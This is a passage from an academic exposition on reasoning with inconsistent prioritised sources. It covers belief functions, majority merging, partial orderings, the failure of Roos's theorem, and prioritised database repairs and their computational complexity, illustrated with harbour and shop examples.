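A sixth source at the top would have to be wrong less than once in 54,000 reports. Priority may therefore be reasonable for a few independent sources of very different quality, but rarely for a long list of independent sources.

Dubois and Fargier (2012), in *A Unified Framework for Order-of-Magnitude Confidence Relations*, study probabilities with the same pattern. A probability distribution is *big-stepped* if every outcome is more probable than all the less probable outcomes combined. For example, the probabilities 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05 are big-stepped, since 0.6 > 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.05, 0.25 > 0.1 + 0.05, and 0.1 > 0.05. Several outcomes may also have the same probability. Dubois and Fargier prove that, with such a distribution, the more probable of two events can be found by comparing how many outcomes each contains at the highest level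 of probability, then at the next level if they are tied, and so on.

Their theorem is about outcomes, but it depends only on sums of positive numbers, so it also applies to sources. If we divide each source's weight by the total weight, the results add up to 1, like the probabilities of outcomes. The sources that affirm X then correspond to one event and those that deny it to another. If the weights are big-stepped, comparing the two sides' total weights gives the same result as comparing their numbers of sources layer by layer, which is what counting inference does. So on a single question with independent sources, counting inference is a special case of the probabilistic rule.

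Roos's claim also has a counterpart in their framework, which they call *negligibility*. If A, B and C exclude one another, and A is more plausible than either B or C alone, negligibility requires A to be more plausible than "B or C". Dubois and Fargier trace this to the idea that someone who accepts two beliefs should also accept both together. Probability does not generally work like this. If twenty independent reports are each 95 per cent probable, the probability that they are all true is only 36 per cent. The ordered logics accept all twenty as long as nothing contradicts them.

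Some results about groups of experts favour priority, but only over a simple majority, which ignores differences in skill. Sapir's *The optimality of the expert and majority rules under exponentially distributed competence* considers decision makers whose skills come from an exponential distribution, in which high values are rare. Following the best member of the group is then far more likely to be the optimal rule than taking a simple majority, especially if the group is large. A weighted vote takes differences in skill into account. If the weights are independent and exponentially distributed, the probability that the best of n sources outweighs all the others together is n / 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 75 per cent for three sources, 31 per cent for five and only 2 per cent for ten.

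### Leaving some belief uncommitted

A source that is right 70 per cent of the time is wrong 30 per cent of the time, so its report that X is true counts to some extent as a warning that X may be false. Often we would rather say that the source may know nothing about the matter, and the theory of *belief functions*, or Dempster–Shafer theory, lets us do so. *Introduction to the theory of belief functions* (Pichon, 2025) traces the theory to Arthur Dempster's work on statistics in 1967, which Glenn Shafer developed into a theory of evidence in 1976. Shafer finds the theory's basic method for combining testimony in a 1699 calculation by George Hooper.

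Suppose that Betty is reliable with probability 0.9, and she says that a limb has fallen on the car. If she is reliable, this is true. If she is not, it may still be true, but her word gives us no reason to think so. We therefore have a degree of belief of 0.9 that a limb fell on the car and 0 that none did, and the remaining 0.1 is uncommitted. This step is called *discounting*. If the source itself is unsure, we discount the support it gives to the claim. By the general formula in *Theory of belief functions* (Martin, 2010), a source with reliability 0.9 that supports a claim to degree 0.8 contributes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the rest remains uncommitted.

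If Sally is equally reliable and independently says the same thing as Betty, our belief rises to 0.99, because at least one of them is reliable with that probability. If they contradict each other, they cannot both be reliable. The harbour example contains such a conflict. Let the radar log have a reliability of 0.9 and the harbour master one of 0.7. Before we compare their reports, there are four possibilities:

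| Which source is reliable | Probability beforehand | Probability given the conflict | What we can conclude about the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.63 | 0 | |
| Only the log | 0.27 | 0.73 | The ship sailed north |
| Only the harbour master | 0.07 | 0.19 | It did not |
| Neither | 0.03 | 0.08 | Nothing |

The conflict rules out the first row. The other three add up to 0.37, so we divide each by 0.37 to make the total 1 again. Our belief that the ship sailed north is 0.73, our belief that it did not is 0.19, and 0.08 remains uncommitted.

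Reliability has a different meaning here than in the earlier calculation, because an unreliable source may still be right by luck. If an unreliable source is right half of the time, the log is right 95 per cent of the time and the harbour master 85 per cent. The earlier method then gives a probability of 0.77 that the ship sailed north, the same as splitting the uncommitted 0.08 equally between the two answers. With this meaning of 0.7, two independent deniers are enough to outweigh the log. Our belief in the northward course falls to 0.45, against 0.50 for its denial. A user who applied one method's reliabilities in the other would set the wrong threshold.

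To apply the method to the whole harbour example, let us give the fisherman a reliability of 0.6 and each letter one of 0.5, and assume that all six sources are independent:

| Claim | Belief for | Belief against | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ship sailed north | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| It carried grain | 0.19 | 0 | 0.81 |
| There was fog | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| The captain was ill | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
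| The mate was ill | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The conflicts leave the fisherman's report unaffected, as they do in preferred subtheories. Belief in the grain falls from 0.7 to 0.19, because the method assumes that the harbour master is reliable either about everything or about nothing. If we thought he could be wrong about the course and still right about the cargo, we would need to give each claim its own reliability. With counting inference, we concluded that the captain and the mate were both ill. Here that conclusion has a belief of only 0.20, the same as the conclusion that neither was ill, because it requires both letters reporting illness to be reliable, whereas the other requires only the third letter to be reliable.

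Discounting a report also differs from adopting the probability it gives. Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Belief Revision with Uncertain Inputs in the Possibilistic Setting*, contrast discounting with Jeffrey's rule, a standard way of revising probabilities, in which "X with 0.9" means that the probability of X must become 0.9. If we applied Jeffrey's rule first to the log and then to the harbour master's report, the probability that the ship sailed north would become 0.9 and then 0.3. In the opposite order it would end at 0.9. The last report would always set the final probability, so the rule does not suit reports that are supposed to count together.

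### Merging by majority

Belief merging can also take account of how many sources agree without using probabilities. It combines the reports of several sources into one consistent account, and majority-style merging does this by choosing the situations with the smallest total distance from the reports. The distance from a situation to a report is the smallest number of atoms whose truth values we would have to change to make the report true. If one source affirms X and three deny it, the situation in which X is true has a total distance of 3 and the situation in which X is false has a total distance of 1, so the majority prevails. Arieli's *Reasoning with Prioritized Data by Aggregation of Distance Functions* combines this method with priority. It first finds the situations closest to the reports in the top layer, then chooses the ones among these that are closest to the reports in the next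 layer, and so on. Sources can then outvote others in their own layer but not those in a higher one.

In the harbour example, Arieli's method lets us conclude that the ship sailed north with grain and that there was fog, but leaves the crew's health open, as ordered theory presentations do. A situation with grain needs only one change to agree with the harbour master, while one without grain needs two. All four combinations of illness have a total distance of 2 from the letters. Arieli also allows a cruder measure, on which the distance is 0 if a report is true and 1 if it is false. With this measure, we learn nothing about the grain but conclude that both officers were ill, as with counting inference. Whether two letters outweigh a third therefore depends on how we measure distance, and neither measure accounts for whether the letter-writers copied from one another.

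### What each method needs to know

To add up weights, we need to know how often each source is right, and small differences can matter. Three deniers who are each right 70 per cent of the time reduce the probability of X to 0.41, but if they are right only 65 per cent of the time, it is 0.58. However, the answer is sensitive to the figures mainly when the probability is close to one half, and then neither answer is much more probable than the other. Rough figures can also be useful. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) concludes that weighting votes can correct for almost any pattern of incompetence among the voters, even when the weights contain random measurement errors.

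The calculation also requires a prior probability. If only one ship in ten leaves the harbour northwards, the report in the log, which is right 90 per cent of the time, raises the probability of a northward course from 10 to 50 per cent. The denial by the harbour master, who is right 70 per cent of the time, then lowers it to 30 per cent. In the ordered systems, it would still follow that the ship sailed north. These systems can represent the usual direction of ships only as a further premiss, which needs a place in the ordering like any other.

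Finally, we need to know how the reports reached us. Shafer (1992) illustrates this in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* with the puzzle of the three prisoners. One of three prisoners, Art, Bob and Carl, will be executed, and Art thinks each equally likely. He persuades a guard to name one of the others who will go free, and the guard names Carl. If the guard chooses evenly between Bob and Carl when Art is the one to die, Art's probability of dying is still one third. It does not rise to one half, even though only he and Bob remain, because the guard could have named somebody in any case.

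Testimony raises the same problem when someone selects the witnesses. Suppose that a lawyer has interviewed ten independent witnesses, each right 70 per cent of the time, and calls three who deny X. If we thought these were the only witnesses, the probability of X would fall from 0.90 to 0.41. But if the lawyer would have called three deniers whenever at least three of the ten denied X, the probability falls only to 0.85, because there is a 62 per cent chance of finding at least three deniers even if X is true. Under a priority ordering, the lawyer would gain nothing by calling more witnesses of the same rank.

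A probabilistic treatment can work without reliabilities. *Probabilistic Entailment on First Order Languages and Reasoning with Inconsistencies* (Rafiee Rad 2022) treats contradictory premisses as uncertain and lowers their probabilities just enough to make them consistent. For p, "if p then q" and ¬q, each premiss can have a probability of two thirds. In the harbour example, the fog report keeps a probability of 1, and each of the other five reports gets one half. This confines the uncertainty to those five, but it does not favour the log over the harbour master, and adding a source that repeats a sentence already in the base changes nothing.

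To use priority, we need only an ordering of sources, which is often easier to get than numbers. But we have to be able to defend that ordering against groups of sources as well as single ones. If we rank the radar log above the letters, we are claiming that no number of letters about the ship's course should change our minds. That is reasonable if the writers all heard the same rumour and it is more likely to be false than the log is, but not if they were on separate ships and each saw the vessel heading south.

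## What an incomplete ordering means, and what it costs to compute with

When an ordering leaves some premisses uncompared, we have to decide which maximal consistent subsets to reason from. Roos tries every linear extension of the ordering and accepts the subset that each one produces, as does Brewka in the version of preferred subtheories for partial orderings. Ryan compares the subsets directly and accepts those that no other subset dominates, as do Hector Geffner and Judea Pearl in conditional entailment. The two approaches agree for ranked orderings but not for all partial ones, so a theorem Roos published that equates them is false in general.

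### Two readings of a gap

To compare two maximal consistent subsets on a given linear extension, we find the most reliable premiss that only one of them contains. The subset that contains it beats the other. Rintanen, who studies both approaches within default logic, defines them in a way that amounts to this:

On the linear-extension reading, S is acceptable if there is a single linear extension on which it beats every rival. On the dominance reading, S is acceptable if it beats each rival on some linear extension, which may differ from rival to rival.

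The definitions differ only in the order of "there is" and "for every". The linear-extension reading requires a single ordering that works against all the rivals, whereas the dominance reading allows a different ordering against each.

The name "dominance" comes from a test that does not mention linear extensions:

> S′ *dominates* S if the two differ and, for every premiss in S but not in S′, there is a more reliable premiss in S′ but not in S.

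Rintanen proves that S′ dominates S exactly when it beats S on every linear extension. If S′ dominates S, the most reliable premiss on which they differ belongs to S′ on every linear extension. If it doesn't, S contains some premiss x that S′ lacks, and S′ contains no premiss more reliable than x that S lacks. S then beats S′ on any linear extension that lists the premisses more reliable than x first, then x, then everything else. The subsets acceptable on the dominance reading are therefore the undominated ones.

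A subset that is acceptable on the linear-extension reading beats every rival on some linear extension of the ordering, so no rival dominates it. Whatever follows on the dominance reading therefore also follows on the linear-extension reading. A finite base has at least one acceptable subset on either reading. Adding comparisons to the ordering can remove acceptable subsets but cannot create them.

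For ranked orderings the two readings coincide. Linear extensions then produce exactly the preferred subtheories, and the earlier argument about counting inference also applies. If S is not a preferred subtheory, we can add some premiss x to it by dropping only premisses from lower layers. If we then add as many other premisses as consistency allows, the resulting set dominates S.

This argument works only if x is more reliable than everything in the lower layers. A partial ordering may not compare x with some of the premisses we have to drop, and then the new subset need not dominate S.

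### Two shops and the weather

Rintanen uses an abstract example with four premisses to show that the readings can differ. The example fits the earlier story of the postman and the milkman if each man also mentions the weather. In that story, p stands for "the bakery was open", q for "the butcher's was open" and r for "it was raining".

| Witness | Surer statement | Less sure statement |
|---|---|---|
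| Postman | The butcher's was shut and it was raining (¬q ∧ r) | The bakery was open (p) |
| Milkman | The bakery was shut and it was dry (¬p ∧ ¬r) | The butcher's was open (q) |

Each man's surer statement is more reliable than his other one, and we know of no other comparisons. The two surer statements contradict each other about the weather. The postman's surer statement also contradicts the milkman's less sure one, q, and the milkman's surer statement contradicts the postman's less sure one, p. There are no other conflicts, so the base has three maximal consistent subsets: everything the postman said, everything the milkman said, and {p, q}.

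No linear extension produces {p, q}. Every linear extension must start with one of the two surer statements, because each of the others is less reliable than one of them. If it starts with ¬q ∧ r, we have to skip q and ¬p ∧ ¬r, wherever they come in the list, and we add p. The result is the postman's testimony. If it starts with ¬p ∧ ¬r, we get the milkman's testimony in the same way. Three of the six linear extensions lead to each result.

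Yet neither rival dominates {p, q}:

| Rival | What we would give up | What we would gain | Is the gain more reliable than the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postman's testimony | q | ¬q ∧ r | Uncompared |
| Milkman's testimony | p | ¬p ∧ ¬r | Uncompared |

So {p, q} is acceptable on the dominance reading. Nothing dominates the other two subsets either, since linear extensions produce them.

On the linear-extension reading, exactly one of the shops was open, and it was the bakery if and only if it was raining. On the dominance reading, at least one shop was open, and possibly both. All three maximal consistent subsets remain acceptable on this reading, so we learn no more than we would without any ordering.

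In the original story, without the weather, both readings rule out that both shops were open. The subset in which both were shut contains each man's surer statement, and it dominates the subset in which both were open. Here the two surer statements would together dominate {p, q} if they were consistent, but they conflict about the weather, so no single rival can contain both.

### Roos's theorem

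Roos defines the conclusions of a reliability theory by linear extensions, but also describes them in terms of possible situations. One situation is preferred to another if the premisses true in it pass the dominance test against the premisses true in the other (Definition 29). The situations to which no other is preferred are exactly those that satisfy some subset produced by a linear extension (Theorem 32).

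With three atoms, the story of the two shops has eight possible situations:

| Situation | Premisses true in it | Is any other situation preferred? | Does it satisfy a subset from a linear extension? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both open, rain | p, q | No | No |
| Both open, dry | p, q | No | No |
| Only the bakery open, rain | ¬q ∧ r, p | No | Yes |
| Only the butcher's open, dry | ¬p ∧ ¬r, q | No | Yes |
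| Only the bakery open, dry | p | Yes | No |
| Only the butcher's open, rain | q | Yes | No |
| Both shut, rain | ¬q ∧ r | Yes | No |
| Both shut, dry | ¬p ∧ ¬r | Yes | No |

The theorem requires the last two columns to have opposite answers in every row. They don't in the first two rows, so the theorem is false for partial orderings.

Half of the claim is true. If a situation satisfies a subset that some linear extension produces, no other situation is preferred to it, for the reason given above. To prove the other half, Roos starts from the premisses true in an undominated situation and tries to construct a linear extension that produces them. Roos takes these premisses one at a time and ranks any premiss that conflicts with the current one below it, unless the ordering built so far already ranks the conflicting premiss higher.

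Applied to {p, q}, the construction might begin with p. The premiss that conflicts with p is ¬p ∧ ¬r, so the construction ranks it below p. Together with the two comparisons we started with, this puts all four premisses in a line:

> q ≺ ¬p ∧ ¬r ≺ p ≺ ¬q ∧ r

The next premiss, q, conflicts with ¬q ∧ r. To keep q, we would have to rank ¬q ∧ r below it, but the line already ranks ¬q ∧ r above q. The construction therefore leaves the line unchanged, and working down it produces the postman's testimony instead of {p, q}. Starting with q produces the milkman's testimony. The proof does not account for this because it uses the *original* ordering to check that an excluded premiss is among the least reliable in some conflict, but the construction has since added comparisons that may reverse the result.

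The error does not affect Roos's deduction process, which works with one linear extension at a time, or the later method that ignores any stable extension whose implied preferences form a cycle. That method correctly discards {p, q}, just as it discarded the subset with both shops open in the original story. The whole theorem holds for ranked orderings. But Roos also uses it to prove general properties of the logic, and those properties need different proofs for partial orderings.

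### Ignorance and incomparability

Which reading is right depends on why the premisses are uncompared. Suppose that each kind of statement has a definite reliability, such as the proportion of similar statements that turn out to be true, and we do not know how the two men's figures compare. One of the linear extensions then gives the true order. The true order might contain ties, but any subset that a ranking with ties allows also comes from a linear extension that breaks them. If a conclusion holds on every linear extension, we would still draw it after learning the true order.

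On this assumption, we should not accept {p, q}. It beats the postman's testimony only on the linear extension that ranks both of the milkman's statements above both of the postman's, and it beats the milkman's testimony only on the extension with the reverse ranking. To defend {p, q} against both rivals, we would have to assume that each man is a better witness than the other. On the dominance reading, we can do this because we compare {p, q} with each rival separately. As a result, we cannot conclude that exactly one shop was open, even though we would conclude this if we knew the order, whatever it was.

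The other possibility is that no common scale exists. Perhaps the postman is surer of what he saw at close range, the milkman is surer of what he remembers vividly, and there is no fact about how much vividness matches a given degree of closeness. There would then be no true order, so a linear extension could not be a guess at it. The dominance test uses only comparisons between statements by the same man. If we replace {p, q} by the postman's testimony, we gain the postman's surer statement but lose the only statement of the milkman's that we had kept. This is a loss on the milkman's scale, and we have no way to weigh it against the gain. In the version without the weather, moving from "both open" to "both shut" exchanges each man's less sure statement for his surer one. That is an improvement on both scales, so it is reasonable to insist on it.

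Whoever accepts {p, q} has kept q at the expense of ¬q ∧ r and p at the expense of ¬p ∧ ¬r, and these choices form a cycle with the comparisons we started from. The cycle would show that {p, q} is indefensible even without a common scale only if keeping one premiss instead of another meant judging it more reliable. It need not mean that, just as a person who cannot compare two job offers can take one of them without judging it better.

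Gaps in an ordering of sources are more often due to ignorance. For example, the radar could be tested against the map, but nobody has done it. The linear-extension reading is therefore the better default for reports. A reasoner who cannot tell which kind of gap is present can rely on any conclusion that follows on the dominance reading, because it also follows on the linear-extension reading.

### Prioritised repairs

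Database researchers faced the same choice when answering queries from inconsistent data. They usually trust the general rules, such as "nobody has two birthplaces", and treat the individual facts as doubtful. A *repair* is a maximal subset of the facts that is consistent with the rules. *Querying and Repairing Inconsistent Prioritized Knowledge Bases* (Bienvenu and Bourgaux, 2020) applies three notions of an optimal repair to data governed by an ontology, a set of general rules about a subject. Bienvenu and Bourgaux credit the three notions to Staworko, Chomicki and Marcinkowski.

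| Kind of repair | Condition |
|---|---|
| Pareto-optimal | No consistent rival contains a new fact with priority over *every* fact that the rival gives up |
| Globally optimal | No consistent rival has, for *each* fact that it gives up, a new fact with priority over that one |
| Completion-optimal | The repair is globally optimal after we fill in the missing priorities between conflicting facts in some way that creates no cycle |

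Global optimality uses the dominance test. Completion-optimality corresponds to the linear-extension reading, because a repair is completion-optimal exactly when it can be built by going through the facts in an order that respects the priorities. *Unambiguous Prioritized Repairing of Databases* (2016) notes that "Pareto-optimal" could replace "globally optimal" in the definition of completion-optimality without changing its meaning. Every completion-optimal repair is globally optimal, and every globally optimal repair is Pareto-optimal.

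Pareto-optimality is a third and weaker requirement. *Using ASP(Q) to Handle Inconsistent Prioritized Data* (Bienvenu, Bourgaux and colleagues, 2026) separates it from global optimality with four facts that conflict in a ring. Suppose a register lists Anna as living in both London and Paris, and as working in both. The rules allow only one home and one workplace, which must be in the same city. For both home and workplace, the London entry is newer and has priority over the Paris entry. There are two repairs, one for each city. The London repair is a global improvement on the Paris repair, because it replaces each Paris entry with one that has priority over it. But it is not a Pareto improvement, because neither London entry has priority over both Paris entries. The Paris repair is therefore Pareto-optimal but not globally optimal.

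*Prioritized Repairing and Consistent Query Answering in Relational Databases* (2009) introduces Pareto-optimal repairs as an approximation to globally optimal ones that is easier to compute. Pareto-optimal repairs also have a natural description in terms of argumentation. Bienvenu and Bourgaux let a set of facts attack another fact if together they form a minimal conflict and the attacked fact has priority over none of the facts in the set. They prove that the stable extensions are then exactly the Pareto-optimal repairs. Roos constructed undermining arguments in essentially the same way in 1989, against every least reliable member of a conflict. Without the later check for cycles, Roos's method would therefore have yielded the Pareto-optimal repairs.

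If every fact has a numerical score and the higher score always has priority, the three kinds of repair coincide, as expected from the result for ranked orderings. Bienvenu and Bourgaux also mention Belabbes and Benferhat's proposal for partial orderings. It extends the ordering to a ranking in every possible way and keeps the facts common to all the resulting optimal repairs. These are exactly the facts common to all completion-optimal repairs, so allowing ties does not change the result.

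### Priorities only between conflicting facts

These priorities differ from a reliability ordering. In the database framework, one fact can have priority over another only if some minimal conflict contains both. The relation must not contain cycles, but it need not be transitive.

The restriction can remove comparisons that affect our conclusions, even though we only need to choose between facts that conflict. In the original story of the two shops, both comparisons are between compatible statements. The postman was surer that the butcher's was shut than that the bakery was open, and these can both be true. If we delete these comparisons, no ordering remains, so the subset in which both shops were open becomes acceptable again, and we can no longer conclude that at least one was shut. The version with the weather also loses both its comparisons, so Rintanen's example cannot be stated in the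 database framework.

In *Towards a Principle-based Framework for Repair Selection in Inconsistent Knowledge Bases*, Jabbour, Ma and Raddaoui (2024) let the ordering hold between any two premisses, not only between those in the same conflict. They show that a repair that is optimal under the full ordering remains optimal when we keep only the comparisons within conflicts. Ignoring the other comparisons can therefore add optimal repairs but not remove any, so we can lose conclusions but not gain new ones.

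The two readings can still disagree under this restriction. Bienvenu and Bourgaux give an example, simplified here, in which four facts describe an animal as a boa, a rattlesnake, a mammal and egg-laying. Under the rules, no boa is a rattlesnake, and neither snake is a mammal or lays eggs. A mammal can lay eggs, as the platypus does. "Boa" has priority over "mammal", and "rattlesnake" has priority over "egg-laying".

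The repairs are {boa}, {rattlesnake} and {mammal, egg-laying}. The last is globally optimal, because neither snake has priority over both mammal and egg-laying. It is not completion-optimal, because any order that respects the priorities starts with one of the snakes, which rules out everything else. As with the two shops, the facts that would together dominate the repair contradict each other. If the gaps in the ordering are due to ignorance, we should conclude that the animal is a snake.

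Cycles are a practical problem because nobody enters thousands of priorities by hand. *A Rule-Based Approach to Specifying Preferences over Conflicting Facts* (Bienvenu, Bourgaux and colleagues, 2025) generates the priorities from rules, and these can conflict. In its university example, one rule prefers facts that were added more recently, and another prefers administrative posts to academic ones for anybody with no recorded teaching. Suppose such a person is listed as a clerk since 2013 and as an associate professor since 2014. The first rule favours the professorship and the second favours the clerical post, which creates a cycle.

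Bienvenu and colleagues study when a set of rules is guaranteed to avoid such cycles, and give several ways to remove cycles when it is not. If we remove both preferences, the two posts become uncompared. We still have a reason on each side but no way to weigh them, which is closer to incomparability than to ignorance. In a database that records only the final priorities, this gap looks the same as one where nobody had any information.

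### Whether general principles can decide

Jabbour and colleagues propose twelve principles for choosing among repairs. One requires that a richer ordering never enlarge the set of chosen repairs, and another that every premiss belong to at least one chosen repair. They judge that the Pareto, global and completion-based methods all satisfy the same nine principles and violate the same three. The principles therefore give no reason to prefer one of these methods to another. (Some of the violations are welcome. A method that found room for every premiss in some chosen repair would have to find room for the harbour master's report, despite the radar log.)

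*Stability*, one of the nine principles, fails for all three methods. It requires that when we add premisses to a base, each repair chosen before is contained in some repair chosen afterwards. Suppose the base contains only the harbour master's report, which is consistent and so forms the only repair. If we then add the radar log, which contradicts the report and ranks higher, the only optimal repair contains the log but not the report, so it does not contain the old repair.

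The problem is more general. *Consistency*, another of the nine principles, requires us to choose the whole of any consistent base. Take any repair R of an inconsistent base. R is consistent, so if we start with R alone as the base, we must choose R. If we then add the remaining premisses, Stability requires us to choose a repair that contains R. R is already maximal, so that repair must be R itself. This holds for every repair, so a method that satisfies both principles never rejects one. But a third principle, *Non-Triviality*, requires a method to reject a repair in at least one case. No method can therefore satisfy all three, although Jabbour and colleagues list them among the nine that a single method can satisfy together. Stability is the one to give up, because a more reliable report should be able to displace an earlier one.

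### What the readings cost

The choice of reading also affects how hard it is to compute the answers. Bienvenu and Bourgaux measure this difficulty by how it grows with the number of facts, while the rules and the query stay the same. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning a time bounded by a polynomial in the number of facts. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ are one level higher, where checking the proof may require solving problems in NP. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. Most computer scientists believe all these classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

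| Question | Pareto-optimal | Globally optimal | Completion-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set an optimal repair? | P | coNP-complete | P |
| Does the answer follow from every optimal repair? | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Does it follow from at least one? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
| Is there only one optimal repair? | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete | P |

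These results hold for a simple and widely used family of ontology languages. Global optimality, which corresponds to the dominance reading, has the highest complexity in every row. We can see a likely reason in the first row. To test whether a repair is Pareto-optimal, we can take each missing fact in turn, add it, remove the facts it has priority over, and check whether the result is consistent. To test for global optimality, we may have to consider exchanging many facts at once, and the number of possible exchanges grows exponentially.

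We can test completion-optimality efficiently without listing the linear extensions, whose number can grow as the factorial of the number of facts. To test a repair, we look at each step for a fact with no unexamined fact above it in priority. We accept the fact if it belongs to the repair. Otherwise, we may skip it only if it contradicts the facts we have already accepted. The repair is completion-optimal if we can examine every fact this way, and it is not if we reach a point where no available fact can be accepted or skipped. We can take the available facts in any order, because accepting more facts can only make it easier to skip others.

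The same test works for Roos's logic. In the story of the two shops, the test rejects {p, q} at the first step, because only the two surer statements have nothing ranked above them and neither is in {p, q}. We also have not yet accepted anything that could contradict either of them.

Bienvenu and Bourgaux show that the transitivity of a reliability ordering makes only one entry in the table easier. If the priorities are transitive, we can tell in polynomial time whether there is only one globally optimal repair. Deciding what follows from every optimal repair remains coNP-complete even if every fact has a numerical score, because facts with equal scores can still conflict in many ways. If the priorities settle every conflicting pair, the problems become easy, since we can find the only optimal repair by going through the facts once in order of priority.

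All these figures are for cases where consistency is easy to check, as it is for simple facts and rules. For arbitrary sentences like those in the harbour example, checking consistency is itself NP-complete, so the total complexity can be higher.

In practice, conflicts often fall into small separate groups. Jabbour and colleagues tested two methods that do not use priorities on a dataset of 46,603 facts about American healthcare professionals, which contained 35,710 minimal conflicts. The conflicts formed 1,888 groups that shared no facts with each other. The median group had 17 facts, although the largest had 2,469. With a limit of one minute per group, the method that chooses the repairs with the most facts finished all the groups, and the other, more elaborate method finished 84 per cent.

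If priorities hold only within conflicts, as the database restriction requires, we can find the optimal repairs of each group separately and combine them freely. With an unrestricted reliability ordering, this can give the wrong result. The original story of the two shops has one conflict about the bakery and another about the butcher's. Each conflict on its own allows either answer, so combining them freely would again allow both shops to have been open, which only the comparisons between the two groups rule out.

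### A cheaper approximation

Bienvenu and Bourgaux also propose a method that avoids most of this computation. It finds the grounded extension of their attack relation between facts by starting with the facts that nothing attacks and repeatedly adding those that the accepted facts defend. This gives a single consistent set, the *grounded repair*, which we can compute in polynomial time for the ontologies in question. Every Pareto-optimal repair contains it, so its conclusions hold whichever kind of optimal repair we prefer.

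In the harbour example, nothing attacks the radar log or the fisherman's report, so we accept both. The log attacks the harbour master's report. The letters about the captain and the mate each attack the third letter, and it attacks both of them. We conclude that the ship sailed north and that there was fog, and lose only the conclusion that the captain was ill if and only if the mate was.

The grounded repair also keeps the customs clerk's report that the ship carried no grain, which contradicts the harbour master's report. The log defends the clerk's report by attacking the harbour master's. Bienvenu and Bourgaux compare this with an earlier method, which keeps a fact only if it has priority over some other member of each conflict it belongs to. That method drops the clerk's report because the clerk ranks below the harbour master. On a ranked base, the earlier method amounts to the repair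 described by Dubois and Prade, which deletes the lowest-ranked premisses of every minimal conflict.

The grounded repair misses facts that survive however we resolve a tie. Suppose two pilots contradict each other, both contradict a lower-ranked mate, and the mate contradicts a cook who ranks lower still. Whichever pilot we believe, we reject the mate's report and can keep the cook's. But the grounded repair is empty, because each pilot's report attacks the other's and we never accept either.

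Bienvenu and colleagues (2026) produced the first implementations of globally optimal repairs and the grounded repair. They used answer set programming, in which the user states the conditions a solution must meet and a general solver searches for solutions. For globally optimal repairs, the program must also state that no set of facts improves on the candidate, so they used an extension of the language that can express "for every solution of this other program". In their experiments, globally optimal repairs were considerably harder to compute than the other two kinds, as the theory predicts. The grounded repair was surprisingly effective and is a sensible first step, because any answer that follows from it needs no further work and only the rest require the harder search.

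## Whether to reject a report whole or in part

Systems that reason from maximal consistent subsets keep or drop whole premisses, so their conclusions depend on how reports are divided into premisses. If we write the harbour master's report as two premisses of the same rank, ¬a (the ship did not sail north) and b (it carried grain), preferred subtheories still leave out ¬a because of the radar log, but they now accept b. If we also divide the letter that denies both illnesses into ¬d and ¬e, counting inference no longer favours the letters that report the illnesses, because each of the four ways to choose between d and ¬d and between e and ¬e keeps two premisses.

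| How we write the reports | Preferred subtheories | Counting inference |
|---|---|---|
| As the sources wrote them | North, fog, both ill or both well | North, fog, both ill |
| Harbour master's report in two | North, grain, fog, both ill or both well | North, grain, fog, both ill |
| Harbour master's report and the third letter in two | North, grain, fog | North, grain, fog |

In the last row, both methods give the same conclusions as ordered theory presentations.

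Brewka noted that his own system treats {A, B} and {A ∧ B} differently, although they have the same meaning. Konieczny, Lang and Marquis, in *Reasoning under inconsistency*, point out that the two bases are equivalent when consistent but typically lead to different conclusions when inconsistent. They regard the comma between premisses as a connective of its own, weaker than "and". Someone who lists A and B separately offers each one even if the other turns out to be false.

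Philosophers have disagreed about whether a logic should respect this difference. In *An amendment*, Belnap found fault with Rescher's *Hypothetical Reasoning* and proposed using a nonclassical logic at a point where Rescher had used no logic. In *Reply to Belnap*, Rescher (1979) objected to playing down the difference between commas and ampersands, or between "what is said in one breath, and what is said in two".

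### When one error discredits the rest

One defence of the difference is that a premiss can stand for a unit of testimony. If a source is wrong about one thing in a statement, we may have reason to distrust the rest of the statement.

Roos discusses this using the base {α ∧ β, ¬β ∧ γ}, which has no reliability ordering. Suppose one guidebook says that a museum is free and opens on Mondays, and another says it is shut on Mondays and has a café. In Roos's logic, we consider each guidebook in turn and can conclude only that at least one of them is right on both points. In a paraconsistent logic, the claim about Mondays is contradictory, but we can still conclude that the museum is free and has a café.

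Roos describes these as a sceptical and a credulous view of sources. We derive as much as consistency allows if we take the credulous view, whereas on the sceptical view we stop believing the rest of a statement once part of it turns out to be wrong. Roos finds the credulous view acceptable for scientific theories about different domains that conflict where they overlap, but prefers the sceptical view for systems that must act on their information.

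However, Roos's logic rejects individual sentences rather than everything a source says. If the second guidebook had mentioned the café in a separate sentence, we would still believe there was a café. Benferhat and colleagues' "suspicious" way of merging two sources is more consistent. It pools everything the sources say if they are compatible, and otherwise keeps only what the more reliable source says. The "trusting" alternative keeps as much as possible of what the less reliable source says, but it works only if the reports consist of simple facts and their denials.

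Rejecting a whole report is also not always the cautious choice, because it can lead us to believe a less reliable source. If we reject everything the harbour master said, we believe the third-ranked customs clerk, who reported that the ship carried no grain. If we reject only the claim about the course, we still accept the harbour master's report that there was grain, because the harbour master outranks the clerk.

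Whether an error discredits the rest of a report depends on what caused it. If the harbour master confused the ship with another one, his claim about the grain probably describes the wrong ship too. If he misjudged the course in the fog but read about the cargo in the ship's papers, we have no new reason to doubt his claim about the grain.

We can put numbers on this. Suppose that each of the harbour master's claims is right 85 per cent of the time. If he confuses two ships, each claim is right only half of the time, by luck. Otherwise, he makes occasional slips, which affect his claims independently. We then learn that he was wrong about the course:

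| Chance beforehand that he confused the ships | Chance that he is right about the grain, given his error about the course |
|---|---|
| 0% | 85% |
| 10% | 76% |
| 20% | 65% |
| 30% | 50% |

In the top row, the error gives no evidence about the grain, so we should reject only the claim about the course. In the bottom row, all his errors come from confusing ships, so the error makes his claim about the grain worthless as evidence. The earlier calculation with belief functions rests on this all-or-nothing assumption.

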